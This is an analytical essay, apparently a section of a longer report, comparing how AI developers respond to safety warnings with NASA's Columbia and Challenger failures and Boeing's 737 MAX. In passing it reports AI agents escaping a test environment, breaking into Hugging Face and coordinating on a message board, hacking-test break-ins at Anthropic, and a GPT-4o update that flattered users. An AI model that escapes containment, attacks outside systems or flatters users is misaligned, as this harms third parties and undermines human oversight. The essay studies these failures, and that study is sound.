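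Anthropic slowed down later than OpenAI. In August it was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it was a general precaution and is weaker evidence of how a developer treats an unwelcome finding than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

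Anthropic's six-week delay may also have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, models the delay and estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, perhaps partly because smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic in the meantime. But the estimate covers only when the danger arrives, and Amodei's stated aim was to be better prepared for it. The delay will have been worth more than the forecast suggests if Anthropic's staff use it to fix real weaknesses, but otherwise it may have gained only a few days.

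### How often do developers ignore warnings?

Nobody outside the companies knows how AI developers have responded to this evidence. Outsiders mostly learn of a warning because it came before visible harm or because the company chose to announce its response. Occasionally an employee tells a reporter or an outside evaluator, but employees have reasons to be careful. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", an account the researchers dispute.

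Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 warnings in a year, and one ignores 50 while the other ignores 500. At each company, five of the ignored warnings end in a public disaster, and the company announces three warnings that it heeded. The public sees eight cases at each company, five of them bad, even though one company ignores warnings ten times as often.

It is unclear whether the public record makes developers look better or worse than they are. The record leaves out warnings that a company ignored without any harm following, which makes the company look better, and faults that a team fixed before launch, which makes it look worse. Zeff's description of the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as "a rare case" can only mean rare among the cases that journalists know about. The same goes for the August pause, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described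 as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities.

An AI incident database built from news articles cannot include warnings that never reached the press. One example is the OECD monitor that lists *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026). Historical comparisons are also limited by which records are public. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares today's developers with the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, whereas organisations that have not had a disaster keep such records private. They acknowledge that their cases can establish how organisations drift towards failure but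 "not how often they end in failure".

The Hugging Face incident became public because the agents attacked a company that noticed and disclosed it. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the May sighting and the June alert might have remained internal. Anthropic's break-ins would probably also have stayed unknown if OpenAI's announcement had not prompted Anthropic to search.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a leading developer can learn of a problem twice and fail to act on it, and one cancelled launch refutes the claim that developers never put safety before a product. But neither case shows that developers usually ignore warnings, and the record is a poor basis for ranking them. OpenAI appears in it more often than its competitors, which could be because it behaves worse, because more people use its products, or because it has published more about its failures.

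Anthropic's review at least gives the total number of test runs, so a rate can be calculated. Six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That rate does not measure how often staff disregard warnings. Estimating that would require a log of every alert and every concern raised by staff, along with what the company did about each. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could produce part of such a log, because responders have to decide whether each severe alarm is false. An outside auditor could then check a sample of the dismissed alarms to see how many were real.

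## What did NASA do with its warnings about Columbia?

The public record on the space shuttle Columbia is much fuller than the one on AI developers. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints many of the e-mails, log entries and meeting transcripts in which NASA's staff discussed the danger, so readers can trace how the warning got from the people who noticed the danger to the people who set it aside.

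The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the physical cause of the accident to a piece of insulating foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and breached the heat shield on the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air got in and melted the wing from the inside. NASA staff knew about the strike by the second day of the 16-day flight.

### Two decades of falling foam

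The tank held very cold liquid oxygen and hydrogen, and the foam stopped ice from forming on the outside. NASA's original specification allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from material lost to normal heating. The designers were strict because even a thumbnail could mark parts of the heat shield. They built the shield to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a penny dropped from a foot.

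Debris hit Columbia on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Engineers said they would have had difficulty approving the launch if they had known this would happen. Debris kept hitting the shuttles on every flight, but the shuttles still came home. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-carved wedge of foam where the shuttle joined the tank. The Board found that this ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to check. NASA had missed two of the seven until the Board asked it to look again.

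NASA's procedure for such events required somebody to resolve any problem that managers classed as an in-flight anomaly, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. In practice this requirement became easy to meet. After the ramp lost foam in 1983, NASA repaired the shuttle's tiles and closed the anomaly without fixing the cause of the foam loss. After a strike in 1992 caused the largest area of tile damage in the programme's history, one NASA office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", and another closed its own by deciding that foam loss was not a safety issue. Accepting a risk means admitting that the foam might hurt somebody, so these claims are very different, but managers came to confuse them. The Board called this gradual acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen the "normalisation of deviance", a term it borrowed from the sociologist Diane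 Vaughan.

NASA's 112 flights without foam destroying a shuttle gave its managers weaker evidence of safety than it might seem. If foam had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, NASA would still have had about a one in three chance of getting through all 112 unharmed. There had also been a near miss in 1988, when debris from a booster rocket knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis. Its commander later said that the heat might have burned through if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to be behind the missing tile. On the second day of that flight, Mission Control had asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera.

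### A deadline that slipped past the flight

On 7 October 2002, during flight STS-112, a piece of foam about 12 inches long broke off the ramp and gouged the insulation on one of the booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing this as an in-flight anomaly, as managers had classed every earlier loss of foam from the ramp that they knew about. Instead, a panel chaired by the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, assigned the tank's project team an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy.

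An action did not have to be complete before the next launch. The team's explanation of why the foam had come off was due on 5 December, although NASA planned to launch the next flight, STS-113, on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's flight, STS-107, which NASA had repeatedly postponed and now planned to fly after STS-113. NASA therefore planned to fly twice more before it expected to know the cause.

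Managers still needed a reason to approve STS-113. At its readiness review on 31 October, the head of the tank project wrongly claimed that the ramp's design had not changed. He also argued that experienced workers had applied the foam and that the risk was no higher than before. These points gave little comfort, since the risk may already have been too high. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that no foam would come off the same area, but the Board called this estimate a sleight of hand. The calculation left out three known losses and treated the left ramp as no more likely to shed foam than the right one, where nobody had ever observed a loss.

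Linda Ham, who later chaired the team managing Columbia's flight, attended that review and did not question the argument. During the flight, she told Dittemore by e-mail that the argument "was lousy then and still is".

Because NASA had assigned an action for the October strike rather than classifying it as an anomaly, its rules also did not require the next readiness review to discuss the strike while the action was open. The documents for Columbia's review did not mention it.

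### Ten flights in under sixteen months

The Board thought the schedule helped explain why managers had treated the October strike so lightly. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA needed to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. NASA had set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, a section of the station. By late summer 2002, meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch date.

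NASA planned to have staff work through the winter holidays and approved a third shift. Even so, managers told NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, in December that the launch would most probably be between 19 March and 19 April, but they kept the February target.

Senior managers told the Board that there had been no undue pressure. Many of their staff disagreed, and the Board sided with the staff. It was more cautious about whether the pressure had changed any decision about foam, writing only that it "may well have." The Board's evidence is circumstantial, because it found no memo in which a manager put the date ahead of safety. The most telling evidence is that, while Columbia was in orbit, most of Ham's questions about the strike concerned whether it would delay the next flight, STS-114, which she was also helping to manage.

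### The flight

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and the foam hit its wing 81.9 seconds after lift-off. Analysts found the strike on film the next morning, but no camera had a clear view. One had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The analysts had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida, to try to get military pictures of the wing in orbit. This was the first of three requests for images.

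By that afternoon, before anyone had analysed the strike, senior managers at NASA and its main contractor had decided that it was no threat to safety and that the analysis could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway, as part of a new Debris Assessment Team co-chaired by NASA engineer Rodney Rocha. Under NASA's procedures, the group should have become a "Tiger Team" with defined duties and a manager responsible for it, but it never did. Shuttle managers gave it little more than a 24 January deadline for its results.

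The engineers estimated that the foam was about 20 inches long and had been travelling at roughly 500 miles an hour, which later proved remarkably accurate. To predict the damage, they used a model called Crater, which calculates how deep a piece of debris will dig into the tiles:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρf^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρt^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, L and d are the foam's length and diameter, and ρf is its density. V is the speed at which it drives into the tile, V₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρt are the tile's strength and density. If the shape and speed stay the same, doubling the foam's diameter doubles the depth. But engineers had checked the equation only against pieces up to 3 cubic inches, and this one was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large.

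The Crater model predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this because the model had overstated the damage in tests and did not account for the tile's stronger lower layer. The first reason is weak, because an equation that overstates the damage from small pieces may understate it for large ones. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. He did not consult Boeing's more experienced analysts in California, who had finished handing over the work that month.

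The front edge of the wing, where the foam had hit, got less attention. It was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, not tiles. A similar equation, based on tests with ice, suggested that debris would break through if it hit at more than 15 degrees. In one of the paths the team considered, the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not break through at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody did any further analysis.

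Because so much was uncertain, the engineers wanted pictures of the wing. On 21 January a manager at the main contractor telephoned NASA manager Lambert Austin to ask what it would take to get them. The same day Rocha, on behalf of the Debris Assessment Team, e-mailed his superiors in the engineering department to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. He went through his own department partly because no flight managers were taking part in the team's work. Because the request came through engineering, shuttle managers regarded it as something the engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

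Hale finally acted on Page's request on the morning of 22 January, and the military began planning how to take the pictures. When Ham heard this from Austin, she asked several managers, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. The managers said no, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes that the Board obtained, Ham said that NASA could do nothing about any damage it saw and the programme did not want to spend the resources. Managers also doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, although nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph.

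Ham kept asking about the danger. About an hour later, she asked whether NASA could say that foam was too light ever to endanger the shuttle. Austin's reply began with "NO". Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist the managers trusted, wrote that a large enough piece could lead to the loss of the shuttle and its crew, but he expected only a shallow gouge this time. The managers therefore knew that foam could be fatal. They relied on Schomburg's forecast that this piece would not be, although he was not an expert on the material at the front of the wing.

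### "Mandatory need"

A contractor's manager told the Debris Assessment Team's other co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". The engineers discussed this at their meeting that afternoon. When the Board later asked them what the phrase meant, most of them shrugged. They could not tell how bad the damage was without pictures, but to get pictures they had to show that the damage was bad. They decided they could not meet the standard.

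NASA normally expected engineers to prove that a flight was safe, but with Columbia they had to prove that it was unsafe. The side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is unclear, and the evidence was bound to stay unclear without pictures. OpenAI's responders worked from a similar default in June 2026, when they let a hacking test continue after a security alert.

The engineers also thought NASA had turned down their own request, but the cancellation was partly a response to Hale's call. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told the Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The day after he wrote the e-mail, a Mission Control official, Barbara Conte, asked whether he wanted her to pursue the pictures through her department. He said no because he thought managers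 would not change their minds without definitive data.

Early on 24 January, the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who ran the flight's engineering support room. The team had found no threat to the flight's safety, but it stressed that it did not know where the foam had hit and that it had used Crater on a piece far larger than any in the tests. An hour later McCormack summarised this for Ham's management team, without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where it had hit, but he described Crater as the official tool and did not mention its limits. Ham asked whether the absence of a burn-through meant there would be no catastrophic damage, only some tiles to replace, and McCormack agreed. The official minutes did not mention the strike. The night before these meetings, Mission Control had already told Columbia's commander and pilot that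 there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

The engineers never concluded that Columbia was in danger. On 27 January Rocha and several colleagues told a manager that they agreed with the team's conclusion, though most of the engineers still wanted pictures. The managers' main fault was stopping the engineers from finding out more, which is closer to refusing to look for evidence than to overruling it. O'Keefe later called the decision "clearly the wrong judgment" (CBS News, *Missed Signals In Columbia Tragedy*).

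Besides the three requests, the Board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Hale's cancelled call and Conte's offer were two of them. On 19 January Rocha also asked whether the astronauts would inspect the wing, and nobody answered. Astronaut David Brown filmed the tank as it fell away and sent down 35 seconds of footage, but nobody asked for the rest. Officials from NASA and the national imagery agency discussed a possible request at an unrelated meeting and took no action.

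The other three involved Michael Card, a manager in NASA's safety office, who raised the idea of pictures with three officials. One was NASA's most senior safety official, who deferred to the shuttle managers. Another agreed on 29 January to accept an offer of military pictures, but only if taking them did not interfere with anything else, and nobody took any. These opportunities were not equally valuable. Brown's footage could have confirmed that foam was missing from the tank but could not have shown the hole in the wing.

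### Could NASA have saved the crew?

After the accident, shuttle managers said they could not have repaired Columbia in orbit even if pictures had revealed the damage, according to VOA. Ham had assumed much the same during the flight. The Board asked NASA to find out whether this was true, and NASA responded with its *STS-107 In-Flight Options Assessment* (2003).

The canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the air were the main limit on how long the crew could stay in orbit. NASA calculated that if the astronauts rested and slept for 12 hours a day, the canisters would last until the morning of 15 February, 30 days after launch. In its scenario, NASA asks for military pictures on the third day of the flight and finds them inconclusive. On the fifth day, two astronauts go outside to look. One stretches from the cargo bay door to the wing, and the other climbs down over the first to see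 the underside.

Staff on the ground would then have worked around the clock on Atlantis, which NASA was already preparing for a launch on 1 March. Atlantis could have launched between 10 and 12 February with four astronauts and flown alongside Columbia, and Columbia's crew could have crossed over in spacesuits. However, Spaceflight Now reported that engineers in April 2003 did not believe Atlantis could have reached orbit in time.

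NASA also considered a repair. The astronauts would have stuffed the hole with metal tools and bags of water, let the water freeze, and bailed out before landing if the wing held long enough. NASA thought the repair was unlikely to work. The Board judged the rescue "challenging but feasible".

NASA called the rescue plan a "best-case" analysis with very little margin. The plan required that nothing go wrong in preparing Atlantis, and there would be no formal readiness review. NASA would also have had to launch four more astronauts with the same kind of foam on the tank. The ramp shed foam on about one flight in ten, and one of the seven known foam losses was fatal, so the added risk to Atlantis was very roughly 1 or 2 per cent. Four astronauts might well have accepted that risk to save seven colleagues, but NASA's leaders would have had to decide without those figures.

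The plan also depended on somebody seeing the damage. In May 2003, before the Board had settled the cause of the accident, its chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, told senators that the flaw might have been only two inches square. He said it was "pretty argumentative" whether any photograph could have detected it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Space Shuttle Columbia Investigation*, 2006). In its study, NASA assumed a six-inch hole or a missing ten-inch seal and excluded damage such as a crack, which would have been harder to recognise.

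Even if Gehman's doubt was justified, a rescue might still have been possible, because a spacewalk could have found damage that a photograph missed. But managers who already thought the foam was harmless might have taken a blurred picture as confirmation and never ordered the spacewalk.

Spaceflight Now concluded that rescue and repair had no real chance, partly because managers had no proof of a breach early in the flight. That is probably right about what NASA would have done, but it is a poor excuse for the managers, who lacked proof partly because they had turned down the chance to look for it.

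The timing also affects how much difference each decision made. The Board thought a rescue was possible only if NASA was certain about the damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January. Ham stopped the request for pictures that day, so they might have come too late even if she had let it go ahead. Page's request on 17 January and Rocha's question on 19 January came early enough, but Hale took five days to act on Page's request, and Rocha never got an answer.

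Nobody can say whether acting on either warning would have saved the crew. Gehman told the senators that NASA would have tried even a plan with a 10 per cent chance of success, but during the flight nobody in charge tried to find out whether such a plan existed.

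## Why do organisations fail to act on warnings they already have?

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked beyond the simplest explanation for the loss of the shuttle, which was that foam broke the wing and Linda Ham stopped the request for pictures. It thought that many investigations go wrong by stopping once they have found the part that broke and the person closest to it. The organisation then fixes the part, replaces the person and wrongly believes that it has solved the problem.

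NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 in much the same way it had lost Challenger in 1986. After Challenger, the managers behind the flawed decisions moved to other posts or retired early, according to Vaughan in *System Effects*. NASA also rewrote many of its procedures, but its safety offices still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check.

The Board's statement of organisational causes therefore starts with the compromises NASA made to get the shuttle approved, followed by years of tight budgets, schedule pressure, and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as a routine one. Under these conditions NASA came to rely on past success instead of testing, and safety information stopped reaching the people who needed it. This account is convincing as history, but many large organisations have tight budgets and poor communication without having fatal accidents.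 The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who worked on the Board's staff, had already proposed a more specific mechanism.

### How NASA got used to damaged O-rings

Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance by studying the Challenger disaster. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. Each joint had a main ring and a backup, and the designers did not expect gas to damage either.

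When engineers first found an O-ring eroded by gas, they treated it as a sign of danger and analysed it. They concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage, so NASA classed the problem as an acceptable risk and kept flying. The shuttle came back safely, and the decision became a precedent. From then on, engineers compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design, so slightly worse erosion looked like a small step. The Board compared NASA's growing body of experience to "an elastic waistband", since each safe return widened the tolerance again.

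In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) found from NASA's records that engineers had agreed with managers on these decisions, not been forced to accept them. The engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had produced the analyses that justified earlier launches.

The evidence was also easy to misread. Flights with damage alternated with flights without any, so each repair seemed to have worked. Some of the worst damage seemed to come from freak conditions. In January 1985 a shuttle flew after three nights of record cold on the launch pad, and hot gas got past a main ring and reached the backup. Engineers realised they needed data on how the rings behaved in the cold, but such weather was rare in Florida and the work got low priority. Later the damage became so frequent that it seemed normal.

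A year later the forecast for Challenger's launch was colder still. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended delaying the launch until the temperature reached at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C). Thirty-four people argued about it by telephone for two and a half hours. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, knew that the cold was "away from goodness" but had no figures to prove it. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. A senior vice president told them to put on their "management hat", and they returned and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next day, killing all seven astronauts.

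NASA already had the figures Boisjoly lacked. After the Challenger disaster, two investigators plotted temperature against damage for every launch and found a clear link. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), thinks this chart would have stopped the launch. Nobody had made one before the launch, partly because engineers had examined each case of damage separately. An organisation can therefore have conclusive evidence without anyone in it realising what the evidence shows.

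Past success misled NASA too. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer on the OECD's AI website, recounts what the physicist Richard Feynman found when he helped investigate the Challenger disaster. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights before Challenger could not show which estimate was right, just as later flights could not prove that foam was harmless. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

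### Why nobody stepped in

Many people outside the booster team could have stopped the flights. Vaughan attributes their inaction to structural secrecy, in which division of labour and hierarchy keep information from those who need it without anyone intending to hide it.

People throughout NASA knew that the rings were eroding, but the reviews did not convey how serious the damage was. Before each launch, the boosters went through four levels of review. At the lowest level, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. Vaughan describes how, by the top level, the review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts and contradictory data were gone. Senior managers could question only what the engineers showed them. NASA's outside safety panel visited too rarely to find the problem on its own, and engineers did not raise it with the panel because they did not think it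 serious.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale the night before the launch. The participants were at three sites with no video link. When Thiokol's managers came back on the line, people at the other sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people elsewhere had been expecting NASA to call off the launch.

Reviews like these can also weaken accountability. Everyone responsible had to sign before a launch, and the Board thought this in effect left "no one accountable".

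### Did anyone weigh lives against money?

A more familiar explanation for such disasters is that managers know about the danger, weigh the harm against the profit and go ahead. Sociologists call a manager like this an amoral calculator. The usual example is the Ford Pinto. According to Vaughan, an internal Ford memo compared the cost of redesigning the car with the cost of the expected deaths, at $200,000 each. The redesign cost more, and Ford kept making the car.

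The presidential commission that investigated Challenger gave a similar impression of NASA, and Vaughan believed it when she began her research. She changed her mind after more than a year, on discovering that what the commission had called rule violations were in line with NASA's rules. For example, NASA had put a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985, and their project manager had waived it before every later flight that year. At NASA, a constraint only required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place and allowed an exception. The commission saw the waivers as disregard for a safety rule.

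Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster was a mistake and not misconduct. Managers followed the rules, but that is weak support for her conclusion, because NASA wrote the rules, and they let a manager lift a launch constraint before every flight without repairing anything. Her better evidence is that all but one of Thiokol's engineers finished the pre-launch call expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. If most of the people arguing for a delay did not foresee deaths, the managers who overruled them were probably not knowingly trading lives for a launch date.

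It is hard to say how common amoral calculators are. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. But public bodies have no profits to protect, and managers who make such calculations have good reason not to record them. The two explanations can also overlap. Frank Cullen, who studied the Pinto case, told Vaughan that Ford's managers may have seen their decision as "simply good business". If so, they did calculate, and putting a price on deaths had become normal to them. That would help to explain their decision, but getting used to pricing deaths is much worse than getting used to damaged O-rings.

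### Can organisations avoid such accidents?

Vaughan explains how people come to misjudge a danger. Other researchers ask whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely at all, and their answers affect who deserves the blame when it goes wrong.

Charles Perrow, the founder of normal accident theory, was the most pessimistic. He argued that in some systems the parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open and contradictory instrument readings misled the operators. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him as writing, "The system caused the accident, not the operators." His theory predicts that such systems will have serious accidents however careful the staff are. The natural remedy is to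 simplify the system or do without it.

High reliability theorists are more hopeful, arguing that good design and management can make up for human error. They recommend dependable parts, a strong safety culture, and an organisation that can switch between central control and letting the people on the spot decide.

The engineer Nancy Leveson shares Perrow's interest in complexity but is more confident that people can manage it. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that both earlier schools confuse reliability with safety. A valve that always opens on command is reliable, but it is dangerous if the command comes at the wrong moment. On this view, safety depends on controlling how parts and people interact. In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld recommend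 that safety staff have influence over decisions, independence from project managers, and direct contact with most of the organisation.

The three schools would explain OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 differently. A follower of Perrow would expect more escapes as long as developers run capable agents on complicated networks, and might want them to give up the riskiest tests. A high reliability theorist would ask why the on-call staff who let the test continue after an alert had not learned to treat a surprise as a reason to stop. Leveson would probably focus on the missing link between the team that saw the agents' message board in May and the leaders who dealt with the outage in July. Blame would fall on whoever chose to run the tests in the first case, on the managers who trained the responders in the second, and on whoever designed the reporting lines in the third.

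None of these approaches is easy to test. If a plant has a clean record, Perrow's followers can say that its accident has not happened yet. High reliability theorists risk repeating NASA's error, because an organisation with few accidents may have been lucky. The Board found neither theory entirely suitable for Columbia and borrowed from both. Leveson's approach seems the most useful for judging a developer, because it identifies specific controls that somebody could have put in place.

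### The Boeing 737 MAX

Vaughan built her theory on the Challenger case, so Challenger is a weak test of it. The Boeing 737 MAX is a better test because it involves a private company and an allegation of deceit. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor data caused software called MCAS to push their noses down repeatedly.

Much of Boeing's story fits the normalisation of deviance. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing responded to pressure from a new Airbus model by modifying the old 737 rather than designing a new aircraft, which was quicker and spared airlines the cost of simulator training. The modified aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate, originally meant for rare, steep climbs. Boeing then gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, and at each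 step somebody judged the change acceptable.

Boeing also trusted past success. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper that applies the study of disasters to AI, reports that Boeing argued to regulators that a military tanker had already proved the system. But the version on the MAX differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was in a poor position to object because Boeing employees did much of the agency's safety analysis and FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers.

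Deception can play a part as well as drift. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with the US Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

Vaughan's account can accommodate this, although people who think a change is harmless would seem to have no reason to hide it. Boeing had a separate reason, because it wanted to avoid the simulator training. An employee could have misled the FAA for that purpose while honestly believing that the aircraft was safe. Drift would then explain the belief, but it would not excuse the deceit. Similarly, an AI developer's staff could sincerely think a model safe and still be dishonest with regulators and the public.

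### Is the same thing happening at AI developers?

Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are drifting in the same way. They say leading developers show four mechanisms at once: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakened oversight. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

Structural secrecy has the best direct evidence, which is OpenAI's admission that the leaders handling the July outage had not grasped the significance of the message board. Barkett and colleagues rely more on safety researchers who left AI companies and complained that the companies put products ahead of safety. Those complaints are better evidence of production pressure, because secrecy did not keep the warning from a leader who heard it and still chose the product.

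There is also good evidence that oversight is weak. AI developers' safety frameworks show that the developers write the frameworks themselves, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. This resembles Boeing's position with the FAA. Barkett and colleagues use the word "erosion", which suggests that outside oversight was once strong, but AI developers never had a regulator like the FAA. NASA is a clearer case of erosion. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe a shuttle safety panel that began in 1981 with members from the safety organisations. By 2000 the shuttle programme ran the panel, which could review only problems that NASA classed as outside its experience, and this excluded the foam.

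AI companies face production pressure because they compete for customers and investors, but it is harder to show that this pressure changed a particular decision. Barkett and colleagues mostly cite general work on AI races, including a theoretical model. Nothing published so far connects OpenAI's decision to let its hacking test continue in June 2026 to a deadline, and the claim that it rushed GPT-4o to market is still an allegation. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September despite the pressure.

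The evidence for false assurance from past success is the weakest. Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident, but it shows only that the agents escaped, not that OpenAI trusted the test environment because earlier tests had gone well. Better evidence would be a memo that justified a release because the previous model had caused no disaster.

Barkett and colleagues admit that they "cannot offer a smoking gun" and that much of their evidence would also fit companies that are learning as they go. They sensibly suggest looking at what prompts a company to change its safety rules. A company that is learning would revise them in response to new information about danger, while one that is drifting would loosen them when competitors get ahead. OpenAI's stricter monitoring after the break-in looks like learning by this standard, but a single revision made under intense public scrutiny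 is weak evidence of a trend.

### Drift without disaster

A more basic objection to arguing from Challenger or the 737 MAX is that we cannot tell from disasters alone how often drift leads to one. Investigators would probably find ignored warnings and tight schedules at many organisations that never had a serious accident, if they had a reason to look.

Barkett and colleagues support their case with a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare. The review is good evidence that normalisation of deviance is common. But if it occurs nearly everywhere and disasters are rare, finding it at an AI developer is weak evidence that a disaster is coming.

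Comparing decisions within one organisation gives part of the answer. NASA acted on some warnings. According to the Board, it stopped launches, sometimes for months, when it found faulty wiring or cracks in certain metal parts. The booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once obtained a two-month delay. The schedule and the hierarchy were much the same in these cases, so pressure alone cannot explain the failures. NASA seems to have acted on the wiring and the cracks because they could obviously lead to the loss of a shuttle, whereas foam and O-rings had a long history of doing no great harm.

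If AI developers are like other organisations, they will tend to act on dramatic findings and neglect familiar, ambiguous ones. This fits some of what is known about OpenAI. It held back work on Astra when it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, but it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users even though testers felt something was slightly off. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern. A company's records of its minor alerts would be a much better test.

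### Is the model the wrong place to look?

Kroll and colleagues also criticise AI developers for looking for danger in the wrong place. Benchmarks, red-teaming and alignment training mostly examine or improve the model. But an accident can happen even if every component works as intended, because safety also depends on the people, incentives and procedures around the model.

One example is software that helped to decide which patients in the United States should get extra care. It used past spending to estimate how ill people were. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, the software underestimated Black patients' needs, and predicting spending more accurately would not have helped. Its developers had been worried about bias but did not see that their measure of illness was biased.

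The Hugging Face incident partly supports this criticism. Even if the model had scored better on benchmarks, the test environment would still have been unsealed and the agents' reasoning unmonitored. However, a model that reliably stopped once it suspected an attack was unauthorised would have helped a great deal. The criticism is therefore a good reason to examine the organisation as well as the model.

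Kroll and colleagues also write that the risks behind past disasters were well known in advance. The O-ring erosion was known in advance, but they leave out Vaughan's main finding that the people who knew about it did not think it would kill anyone.

### Explaining and excusing

Before Vaughan published her book on Challenger, she sent the manuscript to the people she had interviewed. Only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had fought harder than anyone against the launch, and he felt that her account left him no power to act. His own conduct supports his objection, because it shows that someone with the same training, under the same pressure, could see the danger and argue against the launch.

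Vaughan writes that "people must be held responsible" for actions that harm society, and the Board likewise insisted that its interest in NASA's history did not relieve individuals of responsibility. But Vaughan objects that punishment does too little, because whoever takes over the job will face the same pressures.

An explanation excuses people only if it shows that they did not meet one of the conditions for blame. Structural secrecy may excuse a senior manager who never heard about a danger and had no reason to ask. It is a much weaker excuse for a manager who knew they were getting a ten-minute summary of a day of argument and did not ask what it left out. The normalisation of deviance explains why a belief seemed reasonable to the people who held it, but the belief may still have been unreasonable. NASA's engineers could have kept comparing the damage with the original design, and they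 could have plotted it against temperature. Whether their failure to do so was negligent depends on how much care their job required.

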